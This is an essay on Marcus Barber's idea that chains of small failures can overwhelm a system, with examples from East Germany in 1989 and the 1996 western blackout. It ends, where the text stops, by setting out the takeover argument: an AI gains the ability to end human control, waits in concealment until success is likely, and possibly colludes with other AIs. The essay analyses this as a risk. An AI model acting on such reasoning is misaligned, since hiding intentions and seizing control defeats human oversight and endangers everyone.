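# Single catastrophic events and cascades of small failures: Marcus Barber's cascading discontinuity sets and how AI catastrophe could unfold

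## Wild cards and Barber's cascading discontinuity sets

Foresight, also known as futures studies, is the practice of thinking through how the future could differ from the present so that governments and firms can prepare. Most people in the field compare several possible futures, usually as scenarios, rather than forecasting a single outcome, and look for plans that would work in most of them. One of their standard tools is the wild card, a low-probability, high-impact event that surprises those it affects, such as an asteroid strike or a stock market crash.

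In the mid-2000s the Australian futurist Marcus Barber argued that a series of smaller, unplanned, related events can overwhelm a system as completely as one big event. He called such a series a cascading discontinuity set. Other writers on wild cards have mostly assumed that a catastrophe must be one large event. People who study whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, now disagree along the same lines. Some expect an abrupt, large-scale event, while others expect smaller harms to build up. Barber designed his tools for strategists and risk managers, who work mostly with firms and public bodies, so it is not obvious how far his idea applies to AI.

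### How the wild card became a single event

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future first defined the wild card in 1992. Their definition covered both events and developments that were fairly unlikely to happen but would probably matter a great deal if they did. A development can take decades. John L. Petersen, whose book *Out of the Blue* brought the term to a wide readership at the end of the 1990s, wrote only of events that happen quickly. By his definition, a hurricane that wrecks a town in a day is a wild card, but the movement of women into the workforce in the 1950s is not, because it happened too gradually, although he thought it unexpected and of great consequence.

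Petersen insisted on speed because he thought wild cards surprise everyone by arriving too fast for the underlying social systems to respond effectively. His argument depends on trouble coming faster than people can deal with it. One enormous event will create that mismatch, but his reasoning does not show that such an event is the only thing that will.

Later definitions nevertheless tied the concept more firmly to the single event. In *Wild Cards*, a thesis that surveys 71 articles on the subject, Silva (2013) presents a 2009 definition by Sandro Mendonça and colleagues as comprehensive: wild cards are singular, sudden, surprising and shattering. "Singular" here means one of a kind and discrete. Some 65% of the articles in Silva's sample are theoretical, and the definitions mostly record how writers have chosen to use the term and are not findings about how disasters happen.

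Each wild card can be unlikely even when at least one of them is likely to happen. Petersen listed almost eighty. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given decade and that they are independent. The chance that at least one of eighty happens is then 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. Someone who judged the odds of each event correctly, and dismissed each as too unlikely to plan for, would still more likely than not face at least one of them that decade.

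Even a probable event can surprise people. In 2011 the futurist Oliver Markley, who wanted a better way to anticipate wild cards, added credibility as a further scale. In Silva's account of his typology, a Type I wild card is improbable, high in impact and credible. The other three types are all highly probable but differ in credibility. Few people find a Type II event credible, so it surprises them even though they could have foreseen it. People disagree about whether a Type III is credible, and a Type IV is generally accepted.

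A weak signal is an early, incomplete piece of information that may point to a coming change. The strategy theorist Igor Ansoff developed the idea in the 1970s for firms whose planning worked well under gradual change but badly under surprise. Elina Hiltunen, a Finnish futures researcher, has an informal test for weak signals, which is to mention the item to colleagues over coffee and see whether they laugh or insist that it will never happen. But many items that aren't weak signals would get the same reaction. Silva cites the researcher Rossel's remark that once somebody has a particular wild card in mind, it is easy to think of signals that would point to it, but a signal picked up with no scenario in mind need not lead anyone to the wild card.

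The "discontinuity" in Barber's phrase is a marked break in the path something has been following. Philip van Notten and colleagues distinguished two kinds in 2005. An abrupt discontinuity is a sudden change, and it counts as one even if things later return to how they were. A gradual discontinuity is a transition in which new practices and rules displace old ones, sometimes slowly and sometimes quickly. Silva puts the wild card close to the abrupt kind.

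Foresight researchers have paid less attention to both kinds than one might expect. The Great Transition Initiative's *Global Discontinuity*, which uses COVID-19 as its example of a break in historical continuity, attributes this to gradualist theories of change, scientists' caution, the appeal of what is easy to quantify, and scenario writers' closeness to policymaking. If so, Barber was working on a neglected subject in a field that already leaned towards continuity.

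### The conditions in Barber's definition

"Wildcards – Signals from a Future near You", Barber's August 2006 article in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, sharply distinguishes wild cards from discontinuities. He holds that wild cards give no advance warning and have sudden, widespread effects, whereas people can see discontinuities emerging and anticipate them. If he kept to that usage, people should be able to anticipate each discontinuity in a cascading discontinuity set, even when the collapse they jointly produce comes as a complete shock.

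Published summaries give the idea itself in a few lines. Taken apart, they contain six conditions:

1. There are several events.
2. Each is smaller than a wild card.
3. The events are unplanned.
4. They are related.
5. Together they exceed the system's coping capacity.
6. The system ends up where one large shock would have left it, without the resources to go on functioning.

The second condition needs a measure of size, which the summaries do not give. It makes more sense to measure an event by what it would have done to the particular system if it had happened alone than by its physical size, because a single severed cable is a major event for an island that has only one. An event is then smaller than a wild card if the system, with its normal resources intact, would have got through it.

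Whether a series of events forms a cascading discontinuity set depends mostly on the system's coping capacity, the resources it has at a given time for absorbing shocks and continuing to function. These can include money, spare parts, rested staff, public trust and allies willing to help. Suppose a firm with 10 million in reserve loses a big customer, has a warehouse fire and settles a lawsuit, each at a cost of 4 million. It could survive any one of these, but all three within a year would bankrupt it. If they were spread over fifteen years and the firm refilled its reserve in between, they would be ordinary bad luck. So to tell whether events form a cascading discontinuity set, one has to know what resources the system had left when each of them occurred.

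The sixth condition equates only the end states of the two routes. The routes may still differ in likelihood, speed, and the precautions that would block them. The end state also need not be permanent. A bankrupt firm can reopen under new owners, and a government that falls usually has a successor. An existential catastrophe, by definition, allows no such recovery, so a set of events could meet all of Barber's conditions and still be far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

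### Interrelated or disconnected?

The fourth condition is the least settled. In one published summary of Barber's idea the events are "interrelated", and in another they are "seemingly disconnected". These descriptions can just about be reconciled, since linked events may look separate to the people living through them. But a reader who saw only the second summary could reasonably conclude that Barber was describing an accumulation of coincidences, which would be a different theory.

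Imagine five events that would together bring a system down, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all five happening in one year is 1 in 100,000, and a sensible manager would focus on other risks. In a cascade, one failure makes further failures more likely. If the first event still has a 1 in 10 chance, but each later event has an even chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of the full sequence rises to 1 in 160.

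Events can also be related without one causing the next. The five parts may share a hidden weakness, such as a common supplier or the same mistaken design assumption, that makes them fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the weakness has a 1 in 20 chance of being triggered during the year, and triggering it would cause all five events, then the set has at least a 1 in 20 chance of occurring that year, however independent the parts appear.

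These numbers are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend on the particular values chosen, and it affects what people should do. Cutting the links between parts, for instance by isolating the first one that fails, helps against a cascade but not against a shared fault, which calls for parts that differ from one another. Little can be done about coincidence except to hold more in reserve. The word "cascading" in Barber's label suggests a chain of failures, though the word "related" by itself also allows for a shared fault.

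Even when the links are real, people inside the system are badly placed to see them. *Non-Linearities and Futures Thinking*, from the Centre for Strategic Futures, a foresight body in Singapore, uses the example of a bar. A rule about overcrowding affects how many people turn up, but most of the time attendance looks much as it would without the rule, so a bartender who ignores the rule makes good estimates until the night they fail. The Centre thinks organisations are in the bartender's position, especially those absorbed in daily operations and "firefighting". Each small event in a cascading set creates more firefighting, which makes the links even harder to see. "Seemingly disconnected" may accurately describe how such a series looks from the inside.

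### The Reference Impact Grid

In 2004, two years before the article, Barber developed a practical tool called the Reference Impact Grid. Petersen drew up a long list of possible shocks, whereas a strategist using the grid first identifies where a system is vulnerable, then asks what kind of event could exploit that weakness and destabilise the system.

One account of the grid emphasizes the order of work, which takes weaknesses first and events second. Silva describes something closer to a chart, with the scope of an event's impact on one axis and the frame of reference on the other, each running from the personal to the global. Hiltunen lists the levels as personal, local, national, transnational, international and global. The accounts are compatible if the frame of reference specifies whose system is under discussion. An example that Hiltunen uses for another purpose shows why the frame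 has to be chosen before an event can be called a wild card. A sudden death in a car crash leaves a family no time to prepare and is as large as any event could be for them, but it does not register at the national level.

A hospital manager might use the grid with a local frame of reference. The manager would list the hospital's weak points, such as a single backup generator, a single supplier for a critical drug and a night shift with no spare staff, and then ask what could exploit them. One answer is a storm big enough to knock out everything at once, which would appear on any list of wild cards. Another is a combination of a missed fuel delivery, a late drug shipment and a bad week of influenza among the nurses, all too ordinary for such a list. Starting from weaknesses allows both answers, because it leaves open how many events it takes to exploit them. This is probably why the same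 person developed the grid and the cascading set, though the published descriptions do not spell out the connection.

The grid places only one event at a time on its two axes, so a user who wants to study sets of events has to add the combinations by hand. Ten weak points yield 45 pairs and 120 triples, and someone must still judge which of these are related closely enough to matter.

Barber was not trying to estimate probabilities, so it would be unfair to fault him for not offering them. A passage that the foresight service Shaping Tomorrow adapted from his work describes forecasting and trend projection as attempts to extend history, and recommends exploring the space between the possible and the probable instead. Silva reports that Barber meant wild card analysis to "stretch", "expand" and "crack" people's thinking. By that standard, a cascading discontinuity set succeeds if it gets a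 planner to consider a route to collapse that the planner had overlooked. The set gives no evidence that the route is common, so judging that requires looking at cases.

### Hiltunen's gradual changes

In the next issue of the same journal, in November 2006, Hiltunen collected other writers' examples of wild cards and checked whether they met those writers' own definitions. Her criterion was rapidity, the time between when ordinary people can notice a change and when it hits. She calls a change a wild card if that time is short and a gradual change if it is long. She attributes any surprise at a gradual change to our own blindness.

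Hiltunen concluded that most of the so-called wild cards in the literature looked more like gradual changes. They included the leap from horse to car, the leap from typewriter to computer and a future doubling of the human lifespan, all of which take years to get from the laboratory into daily life. Of the fifteen entries in her table, she classified seven as gradual changes, four as wild cards (a hurricane, an asteroid or comet, the attacks of September 11 and a major stock market crash) and four, including the fall of the Berlin Wall, as both. "Most" is therefore accurate only if the mixed cases count as gradual changes. She warned that the classification was subjective and that the table was not a quantitative study.

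This supports Barber in one way. If many of the events that experts classify as sudden shocks had long and visible histories, then single shocks that come without warning are rarer than the literature suggests, and some supposed examples are the last stage of a longer process. Barber and Hiltunen also agree that people can see discontinuities coming.

But a gradual change is not a cascading discontinuity set. The car displaced the horse without a series of distinct unplanned shocks, and no system ran out of the means to cope. Hiltunen's seven gradual cases are slow, which Barber's definition allows, but they lack nearly everything else in it. If anything, they are an alternative to his idea, because they show that large changes can happen without discrete failures. Better candidates are the four cases Hiltunen could not place, such as a lasting shift of the Gulf Stream or jet stream. Petersen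 had listed early indicators of such a shift, including the odd timing of El Niño between 1990 and 1997 and more frequent and intense storms, yet it could still arrive abruptly. That combination does not fit comfortably under either of Hiltunen's headings. *Abrupt climate change* (Bengston, Crabtree and Hujala, 2020) still calls a similar case a wild card, while noting that climate change had been gradual.

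Hiltunen's method also has a weakness that Barber's idea shares, which is that someone who already knows the outcome can search the past and find signs of it. Nassim Taleb included this tendency in his definition of the black swan, a concept closely related to the wild card. A black swan is an outlier with an extreme impact that people explain afterward as if it had been predictable. Hiltunen's readers should therefore ask how many of the gradual changes were visible at the time. Barber's sets raise a similar doubt, since after any collapse one can pick out half a dozen earlier mishaps and call them a set. One way to guard against this is to ask what resource each mishap used up or what later event it made more likely, and to leave the mishap out of the set if there is no answer.

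### East Germany in 1989

The fall of the Berlin Wall is a reasonable test, since Mendonça and colleagues called it a wild card in 2004 and Hiltunen hesitated over whether it was one. The system here is the East German state. In May 1989 Hungary began to take down its border fence with Austria, and in September it let East Germans leave that way. Tens of thousands left within weeks. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, lost his post on 18 October. On 9 November a party official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a press conference that new travel rules applied at once. Crowds went to the crossing points, where guards without clear orders opened the gates. East Germany ceased to exist less than a year later.

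There were certainly several events in East Germany in 1989. Whether each was smaller than a wild card depends on whether the state would have survived it had the others not happened, and it plausibly would have. It had lost far more people to emigration before 1961 and survived by building the Wall. It had also survived a rising in 1953, which Soviet tanks put down, and changes of leader are routine.

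The condition that events be "unplanned" works better if it applies to the series as a whole rather than to each event. Schabowski's slip was an accident, but the Hungarian government made a decision, and the people who marched in Leipzig intended to march. If every event had to be an accident, this case would not qualify, and neither would almost any other case involving people. It does qualify if the condition applies to the series, because nobody planned the sequence as a way of ending the state. The definition then excludes the September 11 attacks, as it should, because the four hijackings were all part of one plan.

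The events were partly a cascade. The exodus through Hungary showed those who stayed that the government was losing control, the marches grew, and under that pressure the leadership changed and drafted new travel rules. The Hungarian decision and the restraint in Leipzig also shared a cause, which was that by 1989 Moscow was no longer willing to use force to keep its allies in power. This reduced East Germany's coping capacity as well. Soviet troops had been the state's largest reserve in 1953, but by 1989 it had lost that reserve without any shock that a list of events would include.

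That complicates the verdict more than the question of accidents does. On a fair reading, the sequence meets Barber's conditions. The state ended as completely as it would have after a military defeat, although its own parliament voted for the final step and most of its citizens welcomed the result. But an account of that autumn's events alone leaves out much of the explanation, because forty years of similar trouble had not brought down the state while its reserve was intact.

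## How small failures can overwhelm a system

Barber described a system that no longer has the resources to go on, but the published summaries of his idea do not explain how a run of small events produces that outcome. At least four mechanisms could. Shocks can use up a reserve faster than it refills. One failure can set off others. Several parts can fail together because they share a fault. A backlog of problems can slow down the people dealing with it, so that the backlog grows. Most real disasters combine these mechanisms. A list of mishaps is not enough to show which of them caused the damage, and preventing the next disaster requires knowing that.

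### Depletion

Suppose a system has a coping capacity of 100, measured in units such as money, spare parts or staff hours. Every d weeks, a shock uses up s of that capacity, which then recovers by r a week, up to the original 100. If s is no larger than r × d, the system recovers fully before the next shock. If s is larger, each shock leaves the system weaker than the last one did, and it eventually fails, however large its initial reserve.

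Suppose a system starts with a capacity of 100, each shock removes 20, and the system recovers 5 a week. Shocks every four weeks do no lasting harm, because the system regains the full 20 before the next one. If shocks come every two weeks, it regains only 10 between them. Capacity is 80 after the first shock, 70 after the second and 60 after the third, and it reaches zero at the ninth, in week 16 (counting the first shock as week 0). The ninth shock triggers the failure but is the same size as the other eight, so an investigator who looked only at week 16 would find nothing unusual about it.

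A larger reserve only delays failure. With a capacity of 200, the system would fail at the nineteenth shock, in week 36, whereas doubling the recovery rate would prevent the failure. Spacing the shocks evenly also understates the risk. Even if shocks came every six weeks on average, five in one day would empty a full reserve.

Depletion partly answers the question of whether the events in Barber's sets have to be related. The shocks in this case do not cause one another and have no common cause, but they all draw on the same reserve. This weak relation explains how events that look disconnected to everyone can still add up. No remarkable coincidence is needed, because each shock is routine and the system only has to keep receiving them.

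The model leaves out the people in charge, who would normally notice after three or four shocks and respond. So depletion is most dangerous where nobody tracks the reserve, as with public trust, or where the reserve belongs to somebody else, as with the Soviet troops who backed East Germany.

### Cascades

The simplest model of a cascade assumes that each failure causes m further failures on average. One initial failure causes m others, which cause m² more. The expected total, counting the first, is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) as long as m is below 1. That gives 2 failures for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. A system with m already close to 1 can therefore become far more dangerous through a change that few operators would notice.

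At m = 1 the sum is no longer finite. When m is below 1, cascade sizes fall off sharply beyond a cut-off, which increases as m approaches 1, according to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020). When m is above 1, cascades tend either to die out early or to spread through much of the network. Even when m is below 1, the average is a poor guide to what an observer would see. If the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of chance events, then at m = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others, although the average total is ten.

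Power companies log line failures to the minute, so engineers can measure m. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) analyzed 10,942 automatic outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. They treated an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came an hour or more after the previous one, and as the start of a new round within the same cascade if it came more than a minute after. This gave 6,687 cascades, and 84% of them stopped after a single round. On average m was 0.28, so the formula predicts 1.39 outages in total for each initial one, compared with the 1.38 recorded.

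The formula fails badly for long cascades, though, because m does not stay constant. Each initial outage led to an average of only 0.17 more, but from the fifth later round on, each outage led to between 0.7 and 1 more. A constant m of 0.28 would give about 0.02 outages in the tenth later round over the 14 years, but the utility had 40. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) fits a curve to the same records, on which the chance that a cascade continues is about one in six after the first round and about four in five after the ninth. Anyone who estimated m from ordinary days would think a large cascade practically impossible.

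One reason for the rise is that every lost line shifts its load onto the others, which then run closer to their limits. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The unfolding and control of network cascades*, contrast this with flu, where each infected contact carries some risk on its own. A power station may be in no danger after losing one neighbour but fail after losing a second. They add that it is a simplification to think of one failure leading to the next, because the state of the whole network changes continuously and parts fail as they cross their limits, sometimes far from the last failure. In the utility's records, 60% of the steps from one round to the next went to a line that was neither the same one nor a neighbour, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles.

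### The blackout of July 1996

The western North American blackout of 2 July 1996 took about half a minute. According to the industry's disturbance report, which the Bonneville Power Administration (2023) released in response to a records request, it began at 2:24 in the afternoon, when current jumped from a 345,000-volt line between Wyoming and Idaho to a tree that had grown too close. Protective equipment correctly switched the line off within a twentieth of a second, but a faulty relay on a parallel line wrongly registered the same flash as a fault on its own line and switched that off too. With two of its transmission lines out, the Jim Bridger power station automatically shut down two of its four generating units, as designed, which should have ended the disturbance.

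Instead, voltages in Idaho and southern Oregon began to sag. About two seconds later, another relay malfunctioned and disconnected a line in Oregon. After another 21 seconds, a line between Montana and Idaho switched off because its voltage was too low and its current too high. Three seconds later, the four lines between Boise and a hydroelectric plant to the west switched off. Two seconds after that, so did the lines carrying more than 4,000 megawatts from the Northwest to California. Automatic equipment then split the western grid into five islands and disconnected customers or generators until supply and demand matched.

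More than two million customers, about a tenth of the total, lost power, most of them for less than half an hour. Whether the system was overwhelmed depends on how much of it is considered. In southern Idaho almost everyone lost power, and restoring it took over six hours. The western grid as a whole survived because engineers had designed it to split into separate parts in an emergency.

Crews had not yet found the tree by the next day, when the same line flashed over to it again, the same relay misfired, and the same station dropped two units. This time, however, operators had reduced the power crossing the region, and a generating unit that had been out of service was supporting the voltage in western Idaho. Voltage around Boise still began to fall, and plant operators made it worse by reducing the output of generators that were near their limits. Idaho Power's controllers then deliberately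 cut off some customers, and the disturbance went no further.

The same initial failures led to a regional blackout on 2 July and a local inconvenience the next day. The controllers had learned what could follow, which helped, but the grid also had more slack on the second day. On 2 July, record summer demand in Idaho and Utah, near-record hydroelectric output and heavy transfers to California had created a combination of flows that nobody had studied, and the grid's coping capacity was already low when the cascade began.

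### Shared faults

On each of those two days, one flash took out both lines because of a bad relay. This is closer to common-cause failure than to a cascade, since the loss of the first line did not overload the second. Anyone who had multiplied the odds of two separate line faults would have thought a double loss on consecutive days almost impossible.

Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. Now add a fault, present 1% of the time, that disables all three at once. The chance of losing all three becomes 1% plus 99% of 0.1%, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times as high.

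Nearly all the risk now comes from the shared fault, so adding safeguards with the same weakness hardly helps. A fourth would lower the risk only to 1.01%, and no number of them could bring it below 1%. Testing the safeguards one at a time would probably not reveal the fault, because it raises each one's failure rate only from 10% to 10.9%.

Copies of one AI model would share its flaws in the same way. Sometimes a safeguard causes the failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

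Common-cause failure is hard to classify under Barber's definition. The failures are small, unplanned and related, but once someone finds the shared fault, people may be tempted to call them a single event.

### When people fall behind

The depletion model assumes that a system recovers at a steady rate whatever state it is in. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) dropped that assumption. They were interested in disasters that contained nothing very unusual, such as the collision at Tenerife airport in March 1977. A bomb at another airport had caused a KLM flight to divert there, and its crew had to deal with a limit on their duty hours, runways too narrow for easy manoeuvring, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the tower. A trained crew could cope with any one of these. The captain eventually began take-off without clearance and hit a Pan Am jet hidden by the cloud,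 and 583 people died.

At the centre of their model is a stock of interruptions that people have not yet resolved. New interruptions arrive at one rate and people resolve them at another, and any that someone handles wrongly stay in the stock. Stress is the pace people need divided by the pace they normally manage:

stress = (interruptions pending ÷ time allowed to clear them) ÷ normal resolution rate

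If a crew normally resolves 10 interruptions a minute and has 20 to clear in the next minute, its stress is 2. The crew's actual rate is its normal rate multiplied by a factor that depends on stress. Moderate stress raises that factor because people speed up, but severe stress lowers it because they lose track of which interruptions remain, fixate on one interpretation of the situation and make mistakes.

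An invented formula with the same shape illustrates this. Suppose a crew with N interruptions pending resolves N × (40 − N) ÷ 30 a minute, and ten new ones arrive each minute. With 10 pending, the crew keeps pace exactly. If the backlog jumps to 20, they speed up to 13.3 a minute and it shrinks again. At 29 they have slowed to 10.6 a minute but still recover. The tipping point is 30. At 31 they resolve only 9.3 a minute, so the backlog grows, which slows them further, and they never catch up. If arrivals rise to 12 a minute, the usual backlog rises to about 14 and the tipping point falls to about 26, so a smaller surge can overwhelm the crew.

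In Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, an organisation absorbed a 100% increase in interruptions that lasted one minute, but a 120% increase of the same length made it collapse. Although arrivals went straight back to normal, the organisation had passed a tipping point and could no longer handle even an ordinary workload. This is the main difference from depletion, where the system starts to recover as soon as the shocks let up.

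Uneven arrivals were also enough to cause a collapse. The simulated organisation survived an average of ten interruptions a minute when the standard deviation was one, but when it was two, a cluster of interruptions at around minute sixty made the organisation collapse within minutes. Rudolph and Repenning ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variability, and the average survival time fell steeply as variability rose. Luck also mattered a great deal, with survival times at the lowest level of variability ranging from 78 to 15,000 minutes.

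Rudolph and Repenning call this a quantity-induced crisis. People know how to deal with each problem but lack the time and attention to deal with them all. In a novelty-induced crisis, they have no suitable response to what they face. The usual advice for novelty is to step back and question one's assumptions. That can be fatal when there is a backlog, because the backlog grows while people step back. Rudolph and Repenning think many crises, perhaps most, involve both quantity and novelty.

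The evidence for the model is weaker than its logic. The stress curve comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which goes back to a 1908 experiment with mice, a maze and electric shocks, and critics doubt that it holds elsewhere. Rudolph and Repenning answer that studies of people under severe time pressure tend to find the curve, and that those that don't often look at stress over weeks or months. Their model also doesn't need the full curve, because a tipping point exists whenever unresolved problems pile up and a big enough pile slows people down, which is hard to deny for a cockpit crew. But their answer to the critics limits the model to crises that last minutes or hours. A ministry or an industry that falls behind over several years can hire people and drop tasks, and the model gives much less reason to expect it to collapse suddenly.

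### Normal accidents and disaster incubation

Two older theories address much of the same subject without separating the mechanisms. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains the two properties he identified. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack or delay between steps, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine. He called such accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them inevitable, though they may be very rare.

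Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators would easily have handled any of the four separately. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were accurate but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Four failures are not a heavy workload, so in Rudolph and Repenning's terms this looks more like a crisis of novelty than of quantity. As for the other mechanisms, tight coupling raises m, and complexity makes shared faults harder to find.

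Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that the Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Exxon Valdez disasters were not normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. Failures in dangerous systems also do not often become catastrophes. After the Bhopal gas leak, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions that made Bhopal so lethal were absent.

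Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had begun earlier and studied longer periods. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he concluded from public inquiries into three disasters that disasters have an incubation period. Events that conflict with people's beliefs about what is safe accumulate, unnoticed or misread, until a further event triggers the disaster. The retrospective *Barry Turner* reprints two passages that bear directly on Barber's idea. In one, Turner held that once enough has accumulated, the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant. In the other, he thought it most unlikely that a string of random events could cause a large disaster unless the organisation's own structure contributed.

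Incubation resembles depletion, but the thing depleted is a set of working precautions, and nobody restores them because nobody has noticed the loss. It can also create common-cause failures, since one mistaken belief may disable several precautions. In July 1996 the tree, the bad relay and the unstudied power flows were all in place before the outage began. Seven years later a blackout hit the northeastern United States and Canada. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists tree contacts, poor training and operators who could not see what was happening among the factors this blackout shared with the 1996 outages.

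Turner's account also covers disasters that Perrow's leaves out. *Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) applies it to Chernobyl, Challenger and Bhopal. This breadth is also a weakness, because almost any history contains some neglected warnings. *Disaster Incubation* (Ansell) summarises a different criticism from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Dekker thinks Turner still focuses too much on finding a broken part, when organisations often drift into danger as people adapt to competing demands and standards slip. If he is right, some disasters develop partly without discrete failures, and a method that starts from a list of events will miss that part.

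### The reply from high-reliability theory

Aircraft carriers and air traffic control have far fewer disasters than we would expect if small failures combine so readily. Researchers including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte studied such organisations and credited their record to good management. Leaders give safety the same weight as performance and get everyone to agree on it, staff learn from near misses, people on the spot can act without waiting for orders, and there is plenty of redundancy. These practices speed up recovery and keep m low.

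Dulac and colleagues object that the examples do not test Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, so it is loosely coupled. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The high-reliability researchers say the organisations they study know almost everything technical about their work, which rules out interactive complexity by definition. Dulac and colleagues also criticise Perrow for considering only redundancy as an engineering remedy. They argue that he therefore concluded too quickly that accidents were unavoidable in systems that engineers could have made simpler or more loosely coupled. *Accidents, Normal*, which is not a neutral source, reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons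 and found high-reliability theory weaker.

Even an aircraft carrier's crew can fall behind, and Rudolph and Repenning discuss a night when five planes were waiting to land on one carrier, three of them with mechanical trouble. The crew eventually sent the plane with the worst problems to an airfield ashore. It ran out of fuel on the way, and the pilots ejected unhurt from an aircraft worth $38 million. Earlier researchers had treated the episode as a breakdown in coordination. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that diverting the plane may have kept the ship from passing its tipping point by leaving the crew with one less problem, though nobody measured the backlog.

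High-reliability theory has a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable. People can change how fast a system recovers and how far its failures spread, and some organisations have kept both within safe limits for decades. But those organisations understood their technology well and worked in conditions that changed slowly.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in the records.

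| Mechanism | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Depletion | The same shock does more harm soon after other shocks than after a quiet spell, but shocks do not become more frequent. |
| Cascade | Failures bunch together in time, and each one makes particular others more likely. |
| Common-cause failure | Parts with something in common fail together far more often than their separate failure rates imply, in no fixed order. |
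| Falling capacity | People resolve problems faster at first, then more slowly while the backlog is still rising. |

Independent outages sometimes happen close together, so bunching alone is weak evidence that one outage led to another. To check for coincidence, Dobson and colleagues gave the same outages random times. When they sorted the shuffled outages into cascades, m dropped from 0.28 to 0.08. They estimate that only about 6% of the outages after the first in each original cascade were coincidences.

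That test can distinguish linked failures from chance, but not a cascade from a common-cause failure, because a storm that brings down ten lines in an hour also produces a cluster of failures. Sorting the records by weather helps distinguish the two. Dobson estimates that the chance of a cascade running to ten rounds or more is 3.7% during storms and 0.4% at other times. Long cascades are therefore much more likely during storms, but storms cannot account for all of them.

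Depletion is harder to detect because detecting it requires a record of the reserve as well as of the shocks. The best evidence is a pair of cases like 2 and 3 July 1996, in which the same failures strike a system under two different conditions. Rudolph and Repenning suggested that the early improvement followed by a decline could warn of falling capacity, but this was a hypothesis they had not tested on a real organisation.

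All these comparisons need records of systems that held up as well as of systems that failed, but accident investigators seldom collect records of the systems that held up. *Accidents, Normal* points out that if conditions A and B preceded an accident, investigators blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had both and ran without trouble. The comparisons also need many cases. Dobson estimates that about 1,000 cascades, roughly two years of that utility's records, are needed to find the frequency of the big ones to within a factor of 1.5. No one has 1,000 collapses of states or financial systems to compare, so people who study those have to reason from what they know of the system's reserves, links and shared parts.

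## The case that AI catastrophe would come as one decisive event

No AI has ever taken control from humanity, so the case for expecting an abrupt catastrophe rests mainly on argument. Part of it is only a matter of definition. The philosopher Toby Ord counts something as an existential catastrophe only if it is "a single decisive event", which excludes any combination of events that is bad in sum. Like the definition of a wild card as singular, his definition determines only what the term covers. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes Ord's passage in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and calls the view that AI existential catastrophe would come as an abrupt, large-scale event the "decisive hypothesis".

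The substantive case is the takeover argument. Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, make the best-known current version. The core is older than either book. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, roughly its first two thirds retell a story that circulated on blogs and mailing lists mostly between 2005 and 2008. The argument has four premises, and both books defend all of them:

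1. Some AI system, or a group of systems acting together, becomes able to end human control.
2. Its aims give it a reason to do so.
3. It has reason to wait until it is likely to succeed, so small failures need not come first.
4. Its first success is final.

The first two premises imply that a takeover is likely, but not that it would be sudden. An AI that sought control might fail publicly many times before it succeeded. The third premise rules out those failures, and the fourth makes the result an existential catastrophe rather than a disaster humanity could recover from.

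### The ability to end human control

Bostrom called this ability a decisive strategic advantage. He thought that an AI much better than people at research, hacking, persuasion and planning could have one, as long as nobody else had anything comparable. A project that went from human-level AI to something far stronger within days would leave its rivals behind, but if this took years, others would probably keep up.

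So far, rival AIs have kept up with the leader. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Ten days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it. In October, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the leaders on cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An AI that tried to seize control in these conditions would face others about as capable as itself, some of them working for the people it was trying to displace.

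The premise allows for a group of systems, though, and rivals who hold one another in check do not necessarily protect anyone else. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the 1790s, yet they divided Poland among themselves. Rivalry between AIs helps people only if some of the strong AIs are reliably on people's side. If every developer trains its models in similar ways and makes the same mistake, the result could be a common-cause failure, however many models there are.

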